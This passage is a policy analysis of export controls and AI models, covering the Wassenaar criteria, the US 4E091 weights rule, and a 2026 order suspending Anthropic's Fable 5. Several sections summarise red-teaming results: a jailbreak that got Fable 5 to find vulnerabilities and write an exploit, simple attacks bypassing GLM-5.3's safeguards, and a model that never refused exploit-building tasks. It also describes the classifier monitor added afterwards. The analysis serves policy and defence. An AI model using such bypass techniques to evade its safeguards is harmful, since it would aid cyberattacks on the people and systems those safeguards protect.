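Under the fourth criterion, members should not normally list an item that another regime controls unless they need additional coverage. Three other groups of supplier states deal with nuclear equipment, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. A proposal to control AI models because they could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore belong in the last of these, the Australia Group.

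### Differences from the US test

| | US rules (Part 768) | Wassenaar criteria |
|---|---|---|
| When officials weigh foreign supply | After a control exists | When members choose items for the list |
| Who can raise it formally | Exporters, other claimants, advisory committees or the Secretary | Member governments |
| Which supply counts | Supply from outside US jurisdiction, with some allowance for allied controls | Supply from outside the membership |
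| Definitions, rules of evidence and deadlines | Yes | None |
| Effect of finding foreign supply | Decontrol, unless the President overrides | None automatically |

Under the Wassenaar criteria, foreign availability is one consideration among several, and members may list an item despite it. They can also take it into account when they review existing entries. Removing an entry requires consensus, just as adding one does, so a company that thinks an entry is obsolete has to persuade its own government to propose the removal, and that government then has to persuade the other members. The United States set out to do this after its 2015 finding on Chinese etching tools.

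A government that cannot get an entry removed can still ease its own controls on the item, as the United States did for etching tools. The Arrangement's guidelines let members grant general licences or licence exceptions for less sensitive listed items, as long as this does not undermine the Arrangement's purposes.

The first criterion also has odd results because it defines foreign supply by membership. Chinese products count because China is not a member, but Russian products do not, even though many members now treat Russia as a main target of their controls. For open-weight models, a Chinese release would be evidence against listing a comparable item, while a French one would not.

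### The General Software Note

The Arrangement's General Software Note exempts some software from the dual-use list regardless of what it can do. One exemption covers software that shops or websites sell to the public from stock without restriction, if users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. Another covers software "in the public domain", meaning software that people may pass on without restriction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which reproduces this definition in EU law, specifies that copyright alone does not remove software from the public domain.

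It is debatable whether model weights are software. The lists define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. Weights might count as technology, which roughly means technical information. The distinction matters little once a developer has published the weights, because a parallel note exempts technology in the public domain.

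An open-weight model that anyone may download and share therefore appears to fall outside the Wassenaar lists. A licence that forbids military use probably does not change this, since it restricts how people use the model, not whether they may share it. A licence that bars people in certain countries from receiving the weights would be a harder case.

This exemption does not depend on foreign supply, so it would apply equally to the first developer in the world to publish a dangerous capability and to the tenth. Privacy International's *Open-source software* traces the exemption to the criterion on effective control, because governments have great difficulty controlling software that anyone can copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that once a developer has published AI weights, export controls can work only at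 other points in the supply chain.

Members could rewrite the notes, and they have already excluded encryption software from the exemption for software on general sale, though published encryption software remains exempt. Individual members can also be stricter than the lists, as the United States was when it controlled published encryption code in the 1990s. Current US rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, treat the exemption for mass-market software as a licence exception that does not apply to a few countries, including Iran and North Korea.

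### Russia inside, China outside

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant challenge to the multilateral control groups. Since 2022 the Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the groups agreed in 2024. Negotiations could be slow even without a veto.

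China applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s. According to SIPRI, the application stalled because members worried about China's record on proliferation, and China then lost interest. New members must produce or export arms or industrial equipment and maintain fully effective export controls, and existing members must agree to admit them. SIPRI suggests reviewing the application again but acknowledges that this would be very difficult at present. It also notes that India and Mexico were once sceptical of the control groups and later joined.

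The United States has also become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, which makes it harder to negotiate new common controls.

### Matching national controls since 2022

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia's veto led a growing number of states whose proposals had stalled to put the same entries into their own laws.

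In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences worldwide for certain quantum computing, chipmaking and industrial 3D-printing items (*Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, 2024). It created a licence exception for exports to countries whose governments had imposed equivalent controls. This gives allies a reason to adopt the controls, since they can then buy the American products without a licence. BIS also said that the United States would seek to have the technologies added to the relevant multilateral list.

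The EU faced a legal obstacle because its member states belong to the Arrangement individually and the Commission has little power to create EU-wide export controls by itself. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that more than half of the member states had added national controls. The Commission feared that exporters would move a product to an EU country that did not control it and export it from there. EU law partly addresses this by allowing a member state to require licences for items on another's national list. The Commission published a new compilation of those lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

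In 2025 the Commission found a broader solution in its power to update the common EU list to reflect international commitments that member states have accepted. In May the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then added the blocked items to the list, with effect from 15 November. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) describes this as the EU's first use of controls that the multilateral groups had not unanimously agreed, an approach often called "Wassenaar minus one". The legal argument is a little strained, since the Arrangement itself had not accepted these commitments. Britain planned similar entries from 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

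The Arrangement still helped to produce these controls. According to SIPRI, it gave governments a place to discuss quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before they acted separately. Russia could keep the plenary from adopting an entry, but the other members could still use the technical work.

Matching controls work best when the governments that adopt them host the main suppliers. This is largely true of advanced chipmaking equipment, which comes mostly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, but much less true of open-weight models, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest. Cooperation among allies also has limits. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older generations of chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. This unilateral step led to more calls for a common EU position.

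### The 2025 plenary and AI models

Members can still agree on less contentious changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems because they no longer considered them militarily significant. The chair did not mention foreign supply as a reason.

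The EU adopted the 2025 decisions in its next annual update, along with further commitments its member states had accepted outside the consensus. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions included equipment for inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, as well as some advanced computing chips. The EU published the update on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The Arrangement's next plenary was due in December 2026, and no results were public by 5 December.

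None of the changes announced in 2025 concerned AI models, and there appears to be no public proposal to list them. Members negotiate in private, so an unpublished proposal could exist. In January 2025, the United States introduced a control on closed model weights on its own, as part of a wider rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

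A proposal to control the most capable models with unpublished weights could plausibly meet the Wassenaar criteria. Developers can guard those weights, and members could set the threshold above the capability of any model available from China. Members would still need an objective measure of capability and Russia's agreement.

In October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The proposal covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not giving foreigners access to a model over the internet. If China applied such a rule to published weights, the foreign supply that critics of safeguard requirements cite could shrink without any international agreement.

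### What a joint safeguard standard could copy

Governments that wanted the same safeguards in open-weight models could write measurable specifications, as the Arrangement does. Countries would interpret a duty to take "reasonable precautions" differently. A specification might name a test of hazardous knowledge, an amount of computing power for an attacker to spend on fine-tuning, and the highest score the model may reach afterwards. Anyone could run the test on any downloadable model, including a foreign one, whereas BIS had to send officials to China to check on etching tools. The results would give regulators a firmer basis for deciding whether a foreign model lacked an equivalent safeguard.

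Such a standard would become outdated sooner than a limit on detonating cord, because a new attack could defeat a safeguard that had passed the test a year earlier. Governments would need to revise it often. They might also have to keep some test questions secret, because a public list of dangerous questions could help people who want to cause harm. That secrecy would make the standard harder for outsiders to check.

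The Arrangement's members enforce its lists by deciding whether a particular buyer may receive an item. This would not work for a published model, which has no particular buyer. Regulators would have to use domestic law to apply the standard to developers before release.

Wassenaar's consensus rule and membership would also be poor models, because Russia could block the standard and Chinese developers would remain outside it. Governments could instead start with a smaller group and reward those that join, much as the US licence exception does. Members might, for example, accept one another's test results. Chinese participation would need a separate channel, such as the US-China talks on AI safety discussed in the section on rules that depend on what other developers release.

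## US export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has tried two kinds of export control on AI models. In January 2025 BIS wrote a general rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one company, Anthropic, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and lifted the order 18 days later. Foreign supply was part of the argument both times, but BIS announced no Part 768 assessment in either case.

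### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerns the chips that developers use to train AI models. BIS required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and caps for most other countries.

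BIS also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The E stands for technology, so BIS was treating weights as technical knowledge, not software. The law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) that these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

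BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Competitors can often read about a model's design or reverse-engineer it, but producing equivalent weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS also noted that someone who has the weights can remove safeguards more easily.

To find out whether a model crossed the threshold, its developer had to count the operations used in all training, including fine-tuning, but not in collecting and preparing data. In BIS's example of a very simple network, each piece of training data takes six operations per weight, two to produce an output and four to work out how the weights should change. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data. If a developer did more than a tenth of the training on unpublished data generated by a single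 other model, it also had to count the operations that produced the data. This presumably stopped developers from staying under the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

Foreign supply helped determine where BIS set the threshold. Models trained with fewer operations than the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so BIS concluded that "imposing controls on such models would be ineffective". Part 768 also uses "ineffective" for a control that foreign supply has defeated. In this case, BIS applied the idea before imposing a control, and it named no foreign models as evidence. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

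Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and BIS planned to refuse most applications for destinations other than the 18 partners. It reasoned that one diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and that copies would then be hard to contain. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could still have stored weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards.

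The BIS entry covered only model weights, so foreigners could still use even the most advanced models over the internet. American companies and companies from the partner countries did not need licences to give their own foreign employees access to the weights.

BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US rules. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking" and thought it unclear whether foreign developers would accept it.

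BIS repeatedly cited national security in explaining the rule, but its formal reasons for controlling 4E091 were regional stability and anti-terrorism. Part 768 covers only items controlled for national security, so no exporter could have used it to challenge the entry, even with proof of an equivalent foreign model. BIS instead wrote two exclusions into the entry.

### Weights that anyone can download

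The first exclusion, in Note 1 to entry 4E091, covered the weights of any model that its developer had published, as Part 734 defines the term. The law firm WilmerHale, in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), expected this to exclude many open-weight models. The White House, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promised that the rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way".

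BIS excluded open-weight models partly because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". With published weights, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products that large developers neglected, such as translation tools. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the risks. BIS said that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider whether to act if the risks grew.

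The exclusion of open weights from 4E091 also follows from a much older rule that published technology generally falls outside the EAR. To control open weights, BIS would have had to create an exception like the one President Clinton made for encryption software in 1996. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that constitutional protection for code as speech, the issue in the 1990s encryption cases, would be a real obstacle to restricting published weights.

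A model derived from published weights also remained outside the control unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a separate, adjustable threshold, whichever was higher. BIS gave a lower figure, 2 × 10²⁵, in its explanation of the rule.

The exclusion applied only once the weights were public, which could have complicated staged releases. An American developer would have needed a licence to give the weights of a very large model to vetted testers in, for example, India before publishing them. It would not have needed one to let the same testers use the model over the internet, or to publish the weights to the whole world at once.

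### A threshold that rises with open releases

The second exclusion covered closed models. BIS did not want to control a closed model if people could already download an equally capable one, because nobody would have a reason to steal the closed model. Note 2 to the entry therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. To calculate that number, a developer had to measure the published model's capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks and assume the most efficient published training methods.

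Three hypothetical closed American models, A, B and C, are trained with 1.5, 3 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations, all above the basic threshold. The table shows what happens to them as developers anywhere publish stronger open models, with operations in units of 10²⁶.

| Strongest open-weight model | Operations needed to match it | Model A (1.5) | Model B (3) | Model C (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
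| After one stronger release | 2 | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
| After another | 5 | Free | Free | Controlled |

The second exclusion has no effect at first because matching the best open model takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The next open release ends the control on Model A, and the one after it ends the control on Model B. Model C stays controlled until someone publishes a model that would take more than 8 × 10²⁶ operations to match.

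If researchers published a better training method that cut the computation needed to match the strongest open model from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁶, recalculating the threshold would put Model B back under control, although Model B had not changed. BIS avoided this by saying that the threshold should not fall when methods improve. The threshold could still rise, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, described it as floating upwards with published models.

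Exporters could classify their own models using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify them.

The closest precedent for the 4E091 exclusion is section 768.10, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of controls on less sophisticated items*, which lifts controls on items no more capable than one already decontrolled because of foreign supply. The exclusion uses the same reasoning, but exporters could have met it more easily because it did not require a finding of foreign availability first. The open model used for comparison could also have been American, since a hostile government can download American weights as easily as Chinese ones.

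The exclusion also compared models much more crudely than section 768.10, which compares every attribute on which a control is based. Note 2 reduces all of a model's abilities to one benchmark score, then converts that score into a number of operations. A closed model that was average overall but unusually good at breaking into computer systems could have escaped control. So could a model whose developer used secret methods to get more capability from the same amount of training. BIS knew closed developers had such methods, because it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

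Critics thought the exclusions left very little to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argued that BIS tried to control AI weights and then exempted most of them, and compared this to guarding a factory whose blueprints were online. BIS could answer that it exempted the models it could not contain and controlled those an adversary could get only by theft or transfer. That answer holds only while closed models are ahead of open ones. If open models are several months behind, as the Singapore Consensus estimated in August 2026, the control on a typical closed model would be effective for about that long.

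### The rule's withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS cited the burden on American companies, the damage to innovation, and the offence to dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. BIS did not mention foreign supply of AI models.

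The withdrawal surprised some lawyers advising exporters. In January, Gibson Dunn had expected the new administration to keep enough of the rule that companies should start preparing. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so entry 4E091 stayed on the control list, unenforced, for almost two years.

The exclusion for published weights survived the rescission of the Diffusion rule because it rested on Part 734. The older chip controls also remained. On the day it announced the rescission, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and about letting customers use American chips to train Chinese models. BIS no longer enforced a general control on closed weights and had no standing rule for deciding when another developer's release made such a control pointless.

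### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

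Anthropic described the order that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The company later said that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that administration officials said they feared hostile actors could bypass the models' guardrails. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company had resisted.

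In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The firm warned that the order could also affect companies that had built the models into their own software, because a foreign employee might use a sales or coding tool without knowing which model it ran on.

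In the Diffusion rule, BIS restricted model weights but not use of the models over the internet. In June 2026 the government restricted use, including by the foreign employees whom BIS had exempted. Restricting weights makes some sense because a company can later cut off a customer who only rents access, so theft of the weights is the more lasting danger. Restricting use also makes some sense because someone who wants help with a cyberattack does not need the weights if the hosted model will provide it.

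Anthropic complied but objected. It said no AI company could make its safeguards perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases if the government applied that standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with transparent rules and technical evidence.

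### How the order ended

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

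Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Anthropic did in return. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests that look dangerous. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work than before. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

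Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- earlier access to new models, and to their safeguards, for government testers
- prompt reports of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented the list as its own commitments, and some of them continued existing cooperation, so it is unclear how much of the list the government had demanded.

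The government had in effect used an export control to get a stronger safeguard, much as it had in 1996, when it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised key recovery. But Anthropic could add the new classifier for every user at once only because it hosts the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model could not have added one for every user.

The first premise of the argument against safeguard requirements concerns a requirement on open-weight models, and neither measure imposed one. BIS exempted open weights from the Diffusion rule, and the June order applied to closed models. The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 also excludes open-weight models, according to *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026). As of early December, the US government has not imposed the kind of rule the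 argument is about.

### Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic argued from the first evening that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. On 30 June it published test results in which many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including eight that it named, reproduced the single exploit demonstration.

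This is in effect a foreign availability claim. Anthropic argued that the restriction achieved nothing because people could get the same help elsewhere. A US official applying the Part 768 criteria would probably have started by removing seven of the eight models from the list, because they are American and the government could restrict them too. Anthropic itself developed five of them. The remaining model, Kimi K2.7, is the important one because it comes from a non-US source and anyone can download it. One such model can be enough to support the claim if it is good enough.

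The evidence came from Anthropic, which stood to gain from the outcome. SEMI also had an interest in the outcome of the 2014 etching case, but BIS sent officials to China to check its claims. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the report, and CAISI tested the safeguards, but the announcement does not say that anyone outside the company repeated the comparison. It also omits how many attempts each model needed and how many false alarms it raised. An attacker would care about both, because a model that finds a real flaw once in a hundred attempts is much less useful than one that finds it every time. Outsiders who had the vulnerabilities from the report could at least check the result for Kimi K2.7, since its weights are public.

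Even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller and cheaper models, passed the exploit demonstration. This strongly supports Anthropic's claim that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but it also means the test was too easy to show whether Fable 5 can solve much harder problems than ordinary models can.

Anthropic did not claim that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 or Mythos 5 overall. In the same announcement, it said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep its users from those abilities. If the control was meant to keep exceptional hacking ability from hostile foreigners, Kimi K2.7 was not of comparable quality by Anthropic's account.

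The two sides were therefore arguing about different things. Anthropic was addressing whether this jailbreak had made attackers more capable, which it probably had not. The government may have been more worried that, if researchers could get past the safeguards within days of the release, someone else might find a way to the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic could respond that in thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But it also expected that someone would eventually find one. Comparing outputs from other models cannot settle how likely that is.

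Anthropic has proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks that would address part of this problem, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion, capability gain, measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It resembles the test of comparable quality, except that the existing tools need not be foreign. The second is the number of different offensive tasks the same technique works for, so a jailbreak that produced one harmless result could still score highly if it also worked on dangerous requests. The others measure how much effort an attack would take and how easily someone could learn the technique.

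The formal procedure would have been of little use to Anthropic because an assessment can take four months, and the order lasted less than three weeks. Officials would also have had no suitable control list entry to compare Kimi K2.7 against. The only entry written for AI models, 4E091, did not cover access over the internet, and BIS was not enforcing it. The government never published a finding on Anthropic's comparison, and Lutnick attributed the decision to lift the order to the work on the model, so the public record does not show whether the existence of Kimi K2.7 affected the decision.

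### Did the order drive customers to Chinese models?

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Z.AI advertised it as accessible across borders. Over the next few days, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three as deliberate responses to the order.

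The order can explain the marketing of the models but not their development. Z.AI could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the model must have been ready or nearly ready when the order came. The release shows that a Chinese company had an open model to offer when American customers lost access to Fable 5. It does not show that GLM-5.2 could do what Fable 5 could, though customers who only wanted a reliable coding assistant might not have cared.

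Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying foreigners access to American AI speeds up the development and adoption of substitutes. If access can end suddenly, foreign governments and companies learn that it is risky to depend on American models, and the easiest alternatives to find are Chinese open-weight models. They note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are already built on Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls had a similar effect by pushing Chinese companies to develop cheap, self-sufficient AI and then give it away.

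The OpenRouter figures show that many users are willing to switch models, but most of that growth came before June 2026, so the order did not cause it. Price is an obvious alternative explanation. OpenRouter's customers are also probably more willing to switch than most users, since the service is designed to make switching easy. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese developers would have caught up if they could have bought as many advanced American chips as they wanted, so the gap may have narrowed despite the controls.

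The case for the order depends on whether the users who switch to Chinese models are businesses or attackers. Anthropic loses business when a company moves its customer service from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, but the move does not help anyone attack a bank. A hacker who wants Mythos-level help cannot get it from a weaker Chinese model, however many businesses use that model. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves accept that a model of this kind could give a hostile actor a real advantage against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed. Even a short restriction could improve security if it gave Anthropic time to fix a weakness before an attacker found it. Because Anthropic hosts the models, the government could restore access once it was satisfied.

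The commercial losses can still become a security problem over time. Developers need revenue to stay ahead, and a control on the most capable model works only while that model is American. Foreign customers who switch to open-weight models also lose the classifiers and abuse monitoring that a hosted service provides. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore propose keeping American models available to the world and regulating them at home. In an open letter published in August, Microsoft (2026) argued for American open models on the grounds that no single frontier model will decide US leadership in AI. Neither proposal addresses what a government should do if it believes a particular model is about to give attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. For that case, Graylin and Rosenwasser point to a change of position by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in June had endorsed mandatory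 testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models.

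## Applying the four criteria to open-weight models

Suppose a US rule required developers to build a particular safeguard into every open-weight model they released, but gave them relief if a foreign developer had released a comparable model without it. No such rule exists, but officials could borrow the four criteria in Part 768 to judge claims for relief. Almost all claims would meet three of the criteria, so the decision would nearly always depend on the fourth, comparable quality.

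### Available-in-fact

A developer that posts a model's weights makes them available almost everywhere at once, whereas a machine can be on sale in one country and unobtainable in another. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, developers around the world could download, run and adapt them, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

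The supply is also permanent, so officials would not need to revisit the finding, as BIS may have to when a toolmaker stops selling. They would still have to fix the date on which a model became available, because developers often offer a model on their own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks. Until it publishes the weights, a developer can watch what its customers do, close their accounts, change the model or cancel the release, so the sensible date is the day of publication.

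BIS ordinarily ignores foreign supply that a buyer could get only under a cooperating government's licence. By the same reasoning, a foreign model should not count as foreign availability if its own safeguard is as strong as the one the American developer wants to drop.

Kimi K3.1 Pro might be such a model. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and by late November it had published the full weights (People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world). Whether it should be excluded depends on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore those abilities. But excluding it would not achieve much, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version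 of Kimi K3, which anyone can still download. A foreign developer's new safeguard limits only what it supplies from then on, so an American developer could still base a claim of foreign availability on Kimi K3.

A safeguard that does little in practice should not disqualify a foreign model. Congress took this view of allied export controls in the amended 1979 Act, which counted supply from a country whose restrictions did not work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and they compared a model that anyone can host with models that Anthropic hosts and monitors. But anyone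 with the weights can repeat the test on GLM-5.3.

The earlier GLM-5.2 shows why officials would need to define the safeguard precisely. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, each with up to 300 turns. An official who looked only at the first result would conclude that the model had a cyber safeguard.

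### Sufficient quantity

For controlled countries, BIS judges sufficient quantity by comparing foreign supply with military needs. The nearest equivalent for a safeguard is the number of copies that would-be attackers need. They need only one, because they can duplicate it for almost nothing, so almost every published model would meet this criterion.

Hardware and skill are the main limits on running open-weight models. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion weights, and CAISI ran a version that stores each one in a single byte, so the weights alone fill about 700 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least five chips, and running the model comfortably takes more. At the same precision, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 20. Few individuals own such equipment, but cloud companies rent it by the hour.

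Open-weight models cost little to run for anyone with a serious purpose. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models. It based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so a criminal who avoided the developers' services to escape monitoring might pay more.

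So these limits exclude casual users more than organised criminals or governments, which matters when the American model is much smaller than the foreign one. An American developer might want to release a model that runs on a laptop and cite Kimi K3 as the foreign equivalent. Even if the two gave equally dangerous advice, a person without money or technical skill could use only the American one. If the safeguard is meant to stop such people, the foreign supply is not sufficient for that purpose, even if millions of copies exist.

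### Non-US source

Models from the Chinese companies Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek would easily meet this criterion. An American open-weight model would not, since the US government can regulate its developer directly. BIS also asks claimants how much a foreign item relies on US technology, which could matter for foreign models trained on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If American companies cut off access, the supply of future models might shrink, but this would not affect weights that are already public.

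### Why general benchmarks mislead

BIS compares items on the attributes that matter to a control's purpose. For a safeguard meant to prevent help with cyberattacks, that attribute is how much a model helps with cyberattacks. Developers and journalists usually compare models on general benchmarks instead, which can give very different results.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 include both kinds. The table compares its percentage scores with those of two closed Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

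| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The three models score nearly the same on science and mathematics, partly because the tests have become too easy to separate them. Mythos Preview scores more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on building exploits. An official who relied on the first two rows would find the models comparable and would lift a cyber safeguard from a model that is far better at attacking computers.

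Another weakness of public benchmarks is that a developer can tune its model to them. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On an unpublished CAISI coding test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

Distillation may widen the gap between a model's general scores and its dangerous abilities. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 warned that models distilled without permission can look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks without matching their full performance. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability but had weak results on exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

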